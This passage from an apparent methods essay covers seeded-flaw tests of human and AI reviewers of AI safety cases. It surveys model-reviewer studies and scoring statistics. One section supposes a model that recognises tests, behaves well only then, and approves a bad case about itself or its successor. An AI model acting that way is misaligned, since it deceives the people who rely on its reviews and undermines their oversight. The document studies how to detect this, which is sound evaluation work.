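| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Readers were more lenient towards bad reasoning when the label listed a human as the main author. Readers who saw an AI label were about as strict as those who saw no label. The two more lenient groups may have read less critically, since they finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who took 28 minutes.

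These were lay readers rating short comments, and the labels gave a type of author rather than a name, so a famous name may not have the same effect. In the BMJ's 1998 test, reviewers who did not know who wrote the paper were less likely to recommend rejection than those who did, although one might expect reviewers to be more lenient when they know who the author is.

In a matched pair, both copies should carry the same information about the authors. To test whether reviewers defer to a well-known developer, the experimenter could describe the company as a leading AI developer in half of the flawed copies and half of the unflawed ones, and as a small start-up in the rest. Comparing the four groups would show whether reputation makes reviewers more generous to every argument or specifically to bad ones. Descriptions are safer than real names because a real company's name should not appear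 on a safety case it did not write.

### Unannounced tests of approval

Volunteers in a study may read more carefully than usual because they know someone is watching, or less carefully because nothing depends on their decision. Investigators can avoid both problems by sending a bogus application to a body that believes the application is real.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported such a test of ethics boards in 2009. These boards decide whether medical researchers may run a trial on people. The investigators invented a company and a surgical gel, and wrote a protocol with obvious risks to patients. They sent it to three boards. Two rejected it and one approved it.

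In 2010 the same office reported on Energy Star, a government label for energy-efficient products. The office's investigators had submitted 20 bogus products, and 15 got the label, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. The programme turned down two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

Journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph used the same approach in 2012. They posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant, modelled on a metal design that its manufacturer had withdrawn, and found a European certification body prepared to approve it.

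One approval out of three shows that a bad application can get through, but the true approval rate for such applications could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. For the ethics boards, however, the average may matter less than the worst, because a company that can choose which board to ask needs only one lax board to get a dangerous trial approved. AI developers who choose their own assessors would have the same opportunity.

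In these tests, a refusal is weaker evidence of good review than an approval is of bad review, because the applications were so bad. A body that approves a petrol alarm clock as energy-efficient has a serious problem, but a board that rejects an obviously dangerous trial might still miss something less obvious, like the ten-minute limit in M's testing log. The investigators also sent no matching sound applications, so the two boards that refused may have recognised the flaws or may just be strict with every application.

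Unannounced tests can reveal that nobody is reading the safety cases, which announced tests can't do because they begin by handing someone the document and asking for an opinion. If M's company approves safety cases because a manager signs whatever arrives on a Friday afternoon, a study of its best reviewers won't reveal that, and training those reviewers to spot fallacies would do little to fix it.

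### Consent, disclosure and removal

Airports routinely test screeners without warning. In a system called threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners know that this happens, but not when. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. The passenger is not suspected, the screener learns immediately about any threat they missed, and the airport can measure the detection rate during normal work.

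A dispute over Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, shows what can happen without such an arrangement. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send Linux's maintainers several small, deliberately flawed changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", to see whether reviewers would notice the flaws. They had not asked permission from anyone in charge of Linux. Their university's ethics board had decided that the study was not human subjects research, although it tested how people review code.

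The researchers said they had stepped in before any of the flawed changes could enter the software, but this did not satisfy the maintainers. In April 2021 a senior maintainer barred the university from contributing, and others rechecked more than 400 of its earlier changes. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

Liu and colleagues also deceived their reviewers, but those reviewers had agreed to take part in a study. The researchers explained the deception as soon as each session ended, and would have discarded the data of anyone who then objected. A company that wants to test its review of safety cases without announcing each test could combine this practice with the airports' system:

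- The company's leadership approves the plan, and reviewers agree in advance that some of the cases they see over the next year may contain planted flaws. They do not learn which cases or when.
- Someone outside the review process keeps a record of every planted flaw and every copy of the document, and can stop the test at any time.
- The flawed case concerns a fictional system, or a real one that nobody can use until the test is over.
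- As soon as the reviewers have recorded their decision, the experimenter tells them about the flaw and withdraws all the copies. This includes any that colleagues have saved as a template or cited in another safety case.
- Results for individuals stay out of performance reviews. Otherwise the reviewers would have a reason to object to everything.

Reviewers also need to treat every flaw they find as real until they are told otherwise. If they get used to seeded-flaw tests, a reviewer may notice a genuine error in a real model's safety case, assume the experimenter planted it, and fail to warn the people about to use the model.

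Reviewers who are told in general terms that planted flaws may be coming will probably look harder, so the measured detection rate may be higher than the rate at a company that runs no such tests. At a company that keeps running them, the extra care is a benefit, and the measured rate reflects how its reviewers normally work.

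## Testing AI reviewers

The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges*. That gives companies a reason to use a language model for some of the reviewing. Models are also convenient subjects for a seeded-flaw test. With human reviewers, the two copies of M's safety case have to go to different people, but an experimenter can give both to the same model in separate sessions, so that it reads the second with no memory of the first. The experimenter can also mix one flawed case into a hundred sound ones, which human reviewers would take far too long to read.

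### Language models and assurance arguments

In the next three studies, researchers tried language models on assurance arguments. They planted no flaws and included no arguments they knew to be sound, so the studies don't give detection or false rejection rates in the sense used here.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) reported the earliest test in *CoDefeater*, using GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. They gave it claims from two assurance cases, one claim at a time, and asked for every reason to doubt each. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other covered a small drone's battery. Human analysts had already written 123 such reasons, called defeaters, for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

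Many of the missed defeaters were doubts about the assumptions behind a claim. For instance, one claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but the model's output did not include this doubt. This gap is worrying because safety cases often contain unwritten assumptions.

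The *CoDefeater* experiment tested brainstorming more than review. The model saw a claim but not the argument and evidence beneath it, so it couldn't tell whether the case had already answered a doubt. For example, it could suggest that the drone's battery monitor was badly calibrated even if the case included calibration records. Some of its doubts were far-fetched, such as budget constraints, though *CoDefeater* does not report how many. But it also suggested five plausible defeaters that the drone's analysts had missed, including attacks by birds.

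*LLMs as Judges* (November 2025) tested something closer to a real review. The researchers took four published GSN cases, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for a messaging server, and turned the diagrams into text. They then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review each case against four criteria, such as whether its syntax was correct and whether anything could defeat the argument. With three versions of the prompt and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews. One co-author rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

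DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score, 1.95 (lower is better), with a prompt that included step-by-step instructions and an example review. GPT-4.1 scored 2.19 with the same prompt. With a bare prompt, the four models' averages were between 2.9 and 3.6. The researchers used these ratings because they had no list of correct answers, but a review can be informative and coherent and still miss an important flaw.

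They did know about a few native mistakes, such as repeated claim labels in the pump case. GPT-4.1 listed all five repeated labels in one review, and the models usually found at least half of such repeats. Gemini 2.0 Flash confused two claims labelled G3 and reported that neither had any support, although one did. A simple program could find repeated labels, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model can judge reasoning. The models also objected when the cases cited documents they had not been given. An experimenter should either supply such documents or tell the model to assume that they exist and say what the case claims they say.

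Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to automate the work of separating good defeaters from useless ones, which someone has to do when a model writes hundreds of them. They used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written about two systems, a car's cruise control and the protection system at CERN. Two people had rated how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where, and why. Their agreement was poor. For the cruise control, they gave the same rating to the stated reason in 42 of 75 defeaters, about what chance would produce.

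Rohlinger and colleagues trained statistical classifiers to predict these ratings from numerical summaries of the text. The summaries came from BERT, a much older and smaller language model than those in the other studies. The researchers trained the classifiers mostly on defeaters where the two people agreed, and tested them mostly on defeaters where they disagreed. They reported an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

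That score seems to give credit for matching either person, because the scores against each person separately are much lower, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69 for the combination of classifiers that Rohlinger and colleagues prefer. When one person calls a defeater "generic" and the other calls it "reasonable", either answer matches one of them. The same combination gave its top rating to the stated reason in 86 of the 92 test defeaters. It might rate nonsense just as highly, and a few deliberately bad defeaters in the test set would have shown whether it does.

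### What counts as success

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) had already criticized how such studies measure success. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a study of how well the models performed. Some researchers had quizzed models about the notation, although the answers are in manuals on the internet. Others had checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written, as *CoDefeater* did. Others had compared models or prompts with one another, which can identify the best one but can't show that it is good enough. *LLMs as Judges*, which came out later that year, has this limitation too.

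Graydon and Lehman have two main objections to testing a model by asking it to reproduce human work. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might be repeating what it had read. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that would extend to full safety arguments in any field.

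A seeded-flaw test can meet the first objection if the experimenter writes new arguments. The experimenter also knows of at least one real flaw, so the test doesn't have to treat one group of analysts' list of flaws as complete. The test meets the second objection only if the arguments are realistic in length and content, because a model that catches the ten-minute limit in a two-page case might miss it in a case that is hundreds of pages long.

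Graydon and Lehman also ask what a company could do instead of using a model. It could give its human reviewers a list of common defeaters, which might work just as well. Checklists did not help in the experiments by Porter and Votta or by Braz and colleagues, so models may easily do better than reviewers with such a list. Testing this requires people and models to review the same cases.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

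Researchers have tested models more rigorously on other kinds of expert writing. Xi and colleagues gave five models the 713 altered copies of scientific papers in FLAWS. A model had planted one error in each copy, and sometimes it was the same model being tested. Some papers appear twice, with different errors. The researchers asked each model to list up to ten passages that contained errors, with the most serious first, and counted the planted error as found if one of those passages matched it.

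| Model | Found by its first choice | Found in its first three | Found in its whole list | Average length of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9% | 19% | 39% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 35% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 23% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 22% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 20% | 3.8 |

GPT 5 scored about twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro when we count the whole list, but its lists were more than twice as long. All five models found roughly one planted error for every 19 to 25 passages they listed. The differences in the fourth column may therefore reflect how readily each model raises objections more than how well it recognises real errors.

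The benchmark does not score the passages a model lists that don't contain the planted error. Some may contain errors that the papers' original reviewers missed, and others are probably false alarms. If GPT 5 lists eight or nine passages for every paper, a person has to check them all, and usually the planted error is not among them.

Xi and colleagues had filtered out the easy errors, so the models would probably catch a larger share of ordinary errors. All five models also date from 2025, and newer models may do much better.

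### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Unlike FLAWS, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) included sound controls. It contains correct and flawed answers to difficult questions in fields such as medicine, science and programming. Experts confirmed the correct answers and described the errors in the rest. Some errors were natural mistakes by a model, while others were planted by experts or by models under expert review.

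They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the newest being OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model had to decide whether an answer was correct or flawed and to explain any error. A Claude model then judged whether the explanation matched the expert's. The table gives the best score any model achieved on each task.

| Material | Right verdict (F1) | Identified the error | Human experts identified the error |
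|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Answers about surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Answers to graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Flawed arguments about a program that reach the right conclusion | not applicable | 40% | 26% |

The human figures come from small groups and sometimes from one person. The 34% for medical exam questions came from a single clinician, and a panel might have done better. Still, the best models were competitive with individual experts on these tasks.

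The last row is the most relevant to safety cases. A case for M can be unsound even if M is safe, and such a case is hard to fault because its conclusion doesn't look wrong. In the programming task, both models and people often missed such flaws, perhaps partly because the experts disagreed about what the flaw was. Still, a test that includes only false conclusions would probably overestimate how well a model can judge reasoning.

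A correct verdict didn't guarantee that the model had found the right error. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as Claude Opus 4's and o3-mini's, but it was worse at identifying the errors. If M's company looks only at verdicts, it may credit a model that rejected the flawed case over a harmless inconsistency in the table of tasks. F1 combines wrongly approved and wrongly rejected answers in one number, so it can't replace a separate false rejection rate.

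Recchia and colleagues ran a check that suggests how much of the shortfall is due to the answer key. They gave o3 both the correct and the flawed answer to each science question and asked it to describe the first error. Even with the correct answer, its description matched the expert's only 79% of the time. An experimenter could run the same check on planted flaws in safety cases. A low score would suggest that the record of the flaw is too vague or that the flaw has more than one reasonable description.

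### Whether faulty reasoning changes the review

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a design much closer to the matched pair. They tested systems that write complete reviews of research papers, and did not ask these systems to hunt for errors. Starting from nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing, they used a language model to make altered copies in which the reasoning no longer held together. It made three kinds of change:

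- It exaggerated a finding. One paper claimed that a method outperformed certain earlier ones, and the altered copy claimed that it outperformed all existing models.
- It added something to a conclusion that no experiment supported, such as a further improvement of 7%.
- It weakened a result but left the conclusion alone. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

They also made copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling in place of American or extra spaces. A system's reviews may vary a little whenever the text changes, and these copies show by how much. Experimenters who test AI reviewers on safety cases should do the same.

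If the systems had noticed the faulty reasoning, their reviews of those copies should have been more critical, said more about soundness and given lower scores. Dycke and Gurevych found no significant effect. The systems failed an easy test, since passing required only that the reviews as a group become more negative, not that any review mention the particular error.

Some of the changes were mild, which makes the failure less serious. Human reviewers might also forgive a paper that claims to beat "all existing models". In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people lowered their overall score only slightly when a paper's main result almost vanished. A stronger test would use flaws that experts agree are fatal. Still, the result suggests that a company can't rely on a general request to review a document. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models such as GPT-4 struggled to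 find planted errors when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked to look for errors. Similarly, human code reviewers were better at finding security problems when told to look for them.

### When the model has read the answers

Suppose an experimenter uses DeepMind's safety case about scheming as a starting argument. The external review, with its 20 defeaters, has been public since April 2026, so a model trained after that may have been trained on it and could list the defeaters from memory. The model may also have memorized the original safety case, and could then spot a planted change without understanding why it matters.

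Xi and colleagues tried to avoid this by using papers first posted after January 2025. The training data for most of the models they tested ended by then, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's extended to March 2025. They also warn that developers may use more recent material in the later stages of training.

New, unpublished arguments are the best protection. The experimenter should keep them off the internet and use only services that promise not to train on what users submit. If a published case is unavoidable, the experimenter can first give the model only the title and ask what is wrong with the case. A detailed and accurate answer would show that the model has seen it, though a vague one would not prove that it hasn't. The experimenter can also reword the passages around each flaw in both copies, which makes the change harder to spot from memory of the original.

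### Sensitivity to the prompt

Small changes in instructions can alter a model's rating of a safety case. In *LLMs as Judges*, the models also rated the safety cases themselves, from 1 for no errors to 5 for full of errors. When step-by-step instructions replaced the bare prompt, GPT-4.1's average rating for the same four cases rose from 2.61 to 3.25, while DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly, from 3.59 to 3.42. Agreement among the four models about which cases were worse was close to chance.

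The order of the material can also matter. A model might weigh the evidence differently if it reads the results sheet before the testing log, and if it sees both copies of a case together, it might favour whichever comes first. The experimenter should therefore show the copies in separate sessions and vary the order of the supporting documents in the same way for both.

The same prompt can produce different answers from one run to the next. In FLAWS, GPT 5 had missed every one of its planted errors in an earlier search, yet it found 31% of them in the main test. Part of that increase came from more lenient scoring, and the model was also reading a PDF instead of the source file, but part of it is probably chance variation between runs.

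A sensible procedure is to choose the prompt using practice cases that are not in the test, and then leave it unchanged. If the company has not settled on a prompt, the experimenter can write several reasonable ones and report the full range of results. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores would make the model look better than it is. The experimenter should also run each prompt several times on every case.

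The confidence the report claims should depend on the number of different cases, not the number of reviews. If a model reviews M's case 100 times and names the time limit in 90 of those reviews, we know that it is good at finding that flaw in that document. We have learned almost nothing about how well it would do on the other five edits, or on safety cases for other models.

### Objections to everything

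A model told to find flaws will usually supply some, as GPT 5 did with its long lists in FLAWS. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, found the same problem when he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to claims in a report on a digital protection system. He writes that "Anything might be a defeater" and worries that long lists will swamp the few issues that matter. The models did not produce the defeater he considered most important, although they did produce its general type.

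Sound controls expose this problem. Suppose a model names the ten-minute limit in 70% of its reviews of the flawed copy, but rejects 90% of the flawed copies and 88% of the unflawed ones. Its verdict is nearly useless to whoever has to approve M, because it rejects unflawed copies almost as often as flawed ones.

Telling the model that the case may be sound can reduce the problem. The instructions should also require it to accept or reject the case, say which objections are fatal, and point to the passage that supports each one. The experimenter can also limit the number of objections, as Xi and colleagues did, and count how many the model raises against the unflawed copy. Objections to anything other than the planted flaw need the same blind judging as human reviewers' objections.

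An instruction to be less critical could easily make the model miss more flaws. The experimenter should test any such change on both flawed and unflawed copies, since it may improve results on one set and worsen them on the other.

### Recognising a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. A short safety case about an invented company and a model called M would be easy to identify as a test.

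If a model recognises that it is being tested, it might simply look harder for flaws than it would in ordinary work, as a person might. It would be more serious if the model had an incentive to approve a particular case, for instance because the case was about the model itself or its successor. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could then get an excellent detection rate and still approve a bad case in a real review.

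The experimenter can make tests harder to recognize by putting flawed cases into the stream of real ones, with the same formatting, tools and instructions. This is simpler than an unannounced test of human reviewers because the experimenter doesn't have to deceive any employees, provided that nobody acts on the model's verdict. After the verdict, the experimenter can give the model the same documents in a new session and ask how likely they are to be a test. If the model detects flaws much more often in the cases it rates most likely to be tests, its overall detection rate is a poor guide to everyday work. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, since a model could conceal that it had recognized a test.

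### Models that miss the same flaws

Using a second model to catch flaws helps most when the two models make unrelated mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one large set of multiple-choice exam questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than guessing would produce. Their mistakes may overlap more or less when they review arguments.

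Bloomfield compared the lists of defeaters from ChatGPT and Gemini Pro and tried the capture-recapture formula on them. The overall list had about 40 defeaters, and the formula estimated a total of about 70. Bloomfield calls this speculative and points out that shared training data undermines the assumption that the two lists are independent. If both models tend to list the same defeaters, the estimate will be too low.

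An experimenter who plants the flaws can directly measure how much the models' misses overlap by recording which models missed each flaw. A model with a lower detection rate can be the better one to add. Suppose model A finds 70% of the flaws and model B finds 65%, all of which A also found. Adding B then catches no further flaws. Model C finds only 40%, but these include half of the flaws that A missed, so A and C together find 85%.

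The experimenter should include people in this comparison too, because a specialist with a modest detection rate might find flaws that every model misses. If a model planted the flaws, a model from the same developer should not be the only reviewer.

### People reviewing with AI help

Many companies will probably use a model to assist human reviewers rather than replace them. OpenAI tried this with code in 2024. It trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written, using examples in which people had inserted bugs and described them. In tests on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT caught more than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones than it did.

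In another experiment from that period, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers review programs that contained injected issues. Those who started from an AI-written review found more minor issues than those who worked unaided, but did not find a greater number of serious ones. They tended to focus on the parts of the program that the AI review mentioned, and they saved no time.

The same thing could happen with M's safety case. If a model lists twelve objections to the wording and omits the ten-minute limit, a human reviewer may spend their time on the wording and never open the testing log. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a case, and that we don't know how well people supervise models. The two people who rated GPT-4's defeaters often disagreed about their quality, so we can't assume that a human reviewer will reliably pick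 out the good objections from a long list.

An experimenter can test the combination by randomly assigning people to review a case alone or with the model's list, and scoring the model alone on the same case. An average detection rate could hide the effect that Tufano and colleagues found, because a gain on the flaws the model lists may cancel out a loss on the others. The experimenter should therefore report separately how often people find the flaws the model missed. If they find 40% of those alone and 15% with the list, the list is distracting them.

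Reviewers could read the case and write down their objections before they see the model's list, so that the list can't steer their first reading away from any passage. This takes more time, but it also lets the experimenter compare each person's objections before and after seeing the list. Some of the lists should include a plausible objection that the experimenter knows to be false, since otherwise a reviewer who accepts whatever the model writes could score as well as one who checks.

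## Scoring detection and acceptance

Whether the reviewers are people or models, the experimenter ends up with written objections and a list of decisions. A hypothetical test has 40 matched pairs of documents, each pair covering a different system and having its own fatal flaw. One is the pair for M, with the ten-minute limit in the testing log. Eighty reviewers read one document each, so no reviewer sees both versions of an argument.

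The reviewers accept 34 of the 40 sound versions and 14 of the 40 flawed ones. The results for the flawed versions break down like this:

| | Accepted the case | Rejected the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Missed the flaw | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The detection rate is 23 out of 40, or 57.5%. The rejection rate for flawed versions is 26 out of 40, or 65%. The two rates differ because three reviewers found the flaw and accepted the case anyway, while six missed it and rejected the case for some other reason.

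The experimenter should report both the rejection rate and the detection rate. Suppose the reviewer of M's flawed case rejects it because of a muddled diagram. The safety team redraws the diagram and resubmits the case, and the time limit is still in the log. That review counts as a success in the rejection rate. In the detection rate, three reviewers who saw a fatal flaw and let the system go ahead count as full successes. They need help judging how serious a flaw is, while the 11 who missed the flaw and accepted the case need help noticing it.

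Of the 17 reviewers who missed the flaw, six (35%) rejected the case for another reason, compared with a 15% rejection rate among those who read a sound version. If missing the flaw meant reading the case as sound, we would expect only two or three rejections. The excess could easily be chance, but some of the six may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what, or the scorers may have been too strict about what counts as finding the flaw.

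*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tally for five language models that checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. In 98% of the correct rejections, the model named the broken requirement. The equivalent figure in the invented test is 20 out of 26, or 77%.

### Deciding whether a comment matches the flaw

The number of reviewers who found the flaw depends on the scorer's judgement, and a generous scorer could have counted 30 instead of 23. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into machine-learning papers and counted an error as detected only if the review correctly identified both its location and its nature, with quoted evidence.

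Location needs some care in a safety case. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, credited a comment only if it quoted the altered passage and a language model then judged that it explained the same error. Under that rule, a reviewer who sees the effect of M's time limit but quotes the results sheet would get no credit. The experimenter should therefore list in advance every passage where the flaw shows. For M, the written criteria might sort comments like this:

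| Comment on M's flawed case | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The testers stopped M after ten minutes, so the 3% may understate what it can do." | Yes | It identifies the right place and the right problem. |
| "The results sheet proves little, because M was still making progress when the attempts ended." | Yes | It points to the results instead of the log, but describes the same problem. |
| "The ten-minute limit is a weakness, though a small one." | Yes | The reviewer reports the flaw and underrates it. |
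| "The testing looks weak." | No | It does not identify the problem. |
| "Fifty attempts per task are too few." | No | It describes a different problem in the same log. |

The criteria should also state which documents count as the review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewing system that keeps a log as it reads. In some of its failures, the system noted an error in the log but left it out of the final review. The detection rate should count only flaws reported to the person making the decision, who can't act on a private note. A separate count of flaws recorded in the notes would still be useful, because failing to report a flaw is a different problem from failing to notice it.

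Two people should separately score every review, including those of sound versions, with the same blinding as the people who judge unexpected objections. If the scorers find a "match" to the seeded flaw in 4 of the 40 reviews of sound versions, those reviewers must have been raising a stock objection, because the flaw isn't in the document they read. Perhaps a tenth of the people who read flawed versions got credit in the same way.

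Suppose the two scorers agree that 21 reviews of flawed versions match and 14 do not, and disagree about the other 5. They agree on 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, but people who gave out credit at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One scorer credits 24 reviews and the other 23. Chance agreement is 24/40 × 23/40 + 16/40 × 17/40, or 51.5%, and kappa is (0.875 − 0.515) ÷ (1 − 0.515), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A third scorer settles the five disputes and credits two of them, which gives the total of 23. If the third scorer had credited none or all of the five, the detection rate would have been 52.5% or 65%, and the experimenter should report that range too.

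A kappa of 0.74 is realistic. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two people who sorted the models' reasons for rejecting good recommendations reached 0.87. Fallacies are harder to agree on. In *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025) wrote explicit tests for 25 fallacies, which three trained annotators applied clause by clause to news and medical texts. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, but most clauses contained no fallacy. Excluding the clauses that both annotators had left unlabelled lowered the range to between 0.47 and 0.72. Easy agreement on obviously irrelevant comments will inflate kappa in the same way if an experimenter scores long lists of comments one at a time, so it is better to measure agreement on whole reviews.

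Scorers should not judge whether the flaw is serious, because the experts who checked the flaws before the test should already have settled that. When Dycke and Gurevych asked annotators whether an edit had damaged a paper's soundness, agreement was only 0.20 on a similar scale.

A language model can do the scoring if people check enough of it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that his first automatic methods for matching comments to errors were too simple. He spot-checked a few cases of the final version and concedes that he could have done more. Alharbi had an author rescore 63 of the model's judgements, and the two agreed on 92% of them. That agreement is good, but small scoring errors matter a lot when detection is rare, and Alharbi's reviewers found only 12% of the errors without special instructions. If a scorer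 wrongly credits 8% of the reviews that missed the flaw, a true detection rate of 12% will look like 19%. Alharbi also used one model, Pixtral-Large, to propose the errors, write half of the reviews and score them all. This may partly explain why its detection rate was higher than the other reviewer's.

### The acceptance gap

Acceptance needs no matching, since every reviewer has to accept or reject. The acceptance gap is the share of sound versions accepted minus the share of flawed versions accepted:

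34/40 − 14/40 = 85% − 35% = 50 percentage points

With only 40 reviews in each group, chance could have moved the result a good deal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for language-model tests, and they apply equally well here. The standard error of a share p from n reviews is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two independent groups, we add the squares:

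standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40) = 0.094, or 9.4 points

The 95% interval is 50 ± 1.96 × 9.4, or roughly 32 to 68 points, so the gap is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

This treats the two groups as independent, although each sound version is paired with a flawed one. Miller recommends analysing the difference within each pair, which gives a narrower interval if arguments accepted in one version tend to be accepted in the other. The gain here would be small. Even if all 14 arguments accepted in the flawed version were also accepted in the sound one, the interval would be about 34 to 66.

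The acceptance rate for flawed versions also deserves its own interval, because it is the number that matters most to anyone who relies on these reviewers. The simple formula is unreliable for small samples, so it is better to use Wilson's, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of about 22% to 50% for the 35% rate (14 out of 40) and about 7% to 29% for the 15% false rejection rate (6 out of 40).

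### Discernment and strictness

A reviewer who rejects everything has an acceptance gap of zero. But the gap can mislead in less extreme cases, since it depends on how strict reviewers are as well as on how well they tell good arguments from bad.

Signal detection theory separates the two. Imagine that each argument gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. Sound arguments produce a bell curve of impressions, and flawed ones produce a second bell curve further along the same scale. The reviewer picks a threshold and rejects whatever looks worse. The sensitivity index, d′ ("dee-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that must decide when to act, gives the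 standard formulas. If H is the share of flawed versions rejected and F the share of sound versions rejected, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the invented test, d′ is z(65%) − z(15%), which is 0.39 + 1.04, or about 1.4. The criterion is about 0.3, and a positive value means the reviewers lean towards acceptance.

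Reviewers with exactly this d′ can produce very different results:

| Reviewers | Sound versions rejected | Flawed versions rejected | Acceptance gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 2% | 26% | 24 points | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| The invented test | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Strict | 40% | 88% | 48 points | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Reject everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 | −2.3 |

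The first three groups can tell flawed arguments from sound ones equally well, so asking the lenient group to be stricter would help. It would do nothing for a group with a d′ near zero, whose members need different skills or more time. (For the last row, z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a rejection and one document to each count, so 40 out of 40 becomes 40.5 out of 41.)

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how a single accuracy score can mislead. They attached to each restaurant recommendation an account of how carefully somebody had checked it, and varied its detail. When the models could not tell which restaurant each piece of evidence described, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed ones. The models still rejected almost all the bad recommendations, but the share of good ones they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. The criterion moved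 from −0.9 to −1.6, reflecting this greater tendency to reject, while d′, which measures the ability to tell good recommendations from bad, rose from 2.4 to 2.7.

Those values of d′ are less reliable than they look. With the most detailed accounts, the models caught every bad recommendation, so the result depends on the correction for perfect scores, which varies with the number of judgements. There were about 285 judgements here, and the same perfect record over 40 would have given a d′ of about 2.0. An experimenter whose reviewers catch every flaw should plant harder ones before comparing values of d′.

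The index also assumes bell curves of equal width, which may not describe a fatal flaw that a reviewer either sees or doesn't. It counts the six reviewers who rejected flawed cases for unrelated reasons as successes, so it can't replace the detection rate. Calculating it requires sound versions of the cases. Litvak had none, and the systems that caught more of his planted errors also tended to make more comments, so his results leave the same doubt as those of Xi and colleagues.

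How strict reviewers should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 80% of submissions are sound. For every 100 submissions, the strict group in the table accepts between four and five fewer flawed cases than the group in the invented test, but rejects 20 more sound ones. The strict group does better overall only if accepting a flawed case is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That seems likely for a case about severe harm from an AI model.

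### How much an acceptance is worth

Someone who hears that reviewers have accepted M's case wants to know how likely it is to be sound. The acceptance rates can't answer that alone, because it also depends on how many of the submitted cases were sound to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two. If s is the share of submissions that are sound, then:

chance that an accepted case is sound = 0.85s ÷ (0.85s + 0.35(1 − s))

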